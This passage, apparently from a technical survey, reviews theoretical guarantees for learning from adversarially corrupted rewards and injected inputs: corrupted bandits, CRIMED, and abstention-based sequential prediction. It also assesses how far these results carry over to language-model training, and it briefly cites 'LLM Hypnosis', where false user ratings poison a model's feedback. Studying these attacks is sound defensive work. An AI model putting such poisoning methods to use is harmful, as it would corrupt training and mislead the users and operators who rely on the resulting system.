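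Low regret requires the learner to stop testing an option that looks bad. Suppose two options have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, and there are a million rounds. Leaving out constants, the learner can test the worse option only about 86 times if it is to keep regret low. If an attacker makes the better option look worse at the start, the learner may not test it again for a long time after the attack ends, and it loses an average of 0.4 per round until it does.

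These guarantees are most useful when the total corruption, C, is small. If an attacker fully falsifies 1% of the rewards in a million rounds, C can reach 10,000. The upper limit on regret is then about 345,000, again ignoring constants, compared with a regret of 400,000 for a learner that always chooses the worse option.

*CRIMED* (2023) considers false rewards of any size that arrive at random, and derives lower and upper bounds on regret. The contamination limit applies here too. If the rewards are normal with variance 1 and 10% are false, an attacker can make options with average rewards of 0 and 0.28 look identical, so no learner can find the better one. By contrast, the linear problems that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues classify as robust resist small amounts of corruption even if the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defence.

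Bandit results apply fairly directly when an operator uses live ratings to choose among a few checkpoints. They apply much less directly to training a language model, where each prompt has an enormous number of possible answers and the same prompt rarely appears twice.

### Learning with the right to abstain

A more encouraging result applies when the learner can decline to answer. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers a stream of inputs, each belonging to one of two classes. Some inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can insert any number of others. The learner either predicts the class or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but abstaining counts only if the input was not inserted by the attacker.

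The attacker can choose the inputs but not falsify their labels. Even so, a learner that must always answer can make endless mistakes on a simple problem. Suppose an input between 0 and 1 is positive if it is above some unknown threshold. The attacker can keep choosing inputs in the interval where the threshold might still be, and the learner can be wrong every time.

When the learner can abstain, the number of mistakes depends on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way. For the threshold problem, d is 1. If the learner knows the distribution of honest inputs, the method by Goel and colleagues has a total error of order d² log T over T inputs, however many the attacker inserts.

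Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to d log T. For the threshold problem with honest inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, their method works like this:

1. Let L be the length of the interval where the threshold might be, and calculate a potential of 1 + βL, where β is a large number.
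2. When an input arrives, calculate what the potential would be after each possible label.
3. If both labels would leave more than three-quarters of the potential, abstain. Otherwise, predict the label that would leave more.
4. Use the correct label to shorten the interval.

A wrong prediction removes at least a quarter of the potential, which never falls below 1. Both labels can leave more than three-quarters of the potential only if the interval's length L is less than 1/β, and an honest input rarely lands in such a short interval. With a million inputs and β set to a million, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and abstains on at most two honest inputs on average.

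This guarantee depends on knowing the distribution of honest inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that learning is still possible without that knowledge if the attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off in this setting. A learner that balances mistakes against abstentions on honest inputs makes about √(dT) of each. For the threshold problem with a million inputs, that is on the order of 1,000, compared with 48 mistakes when the distribution is known, so a reliable prior on the inputs is very valuable.

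If the attacker adapts and the distribution is unknown, the guarantees for linear classifiers include a term of p⁵ log⁵ T, where p is the number of features and T is the number of inputs. With two features and a million inputs, that term is about 16 million even ignoring constants, so the guarantee becomes useful only for much longer streams.

The setting covers evasion as well as poisoning, but these guarantees all assume correct labels, so they don't cover the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, where a malicious user gives a false thumbs-up. They also assume that one of the available models is always right, which makes little sense for questions of taste.

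At the scale of a language model, the limit on mistakes is meaningless because it can exceed the number of inputs. If the model's VC dimension were 7 billion, one for each weight in a small modern model, the limit for a million inputs would be more than 300 billion mistakes. The method also has to calculate the probability that the models still under consideration can label a random set of inputs in every possible way, and nobody has a practical way to do that for a large neural network.
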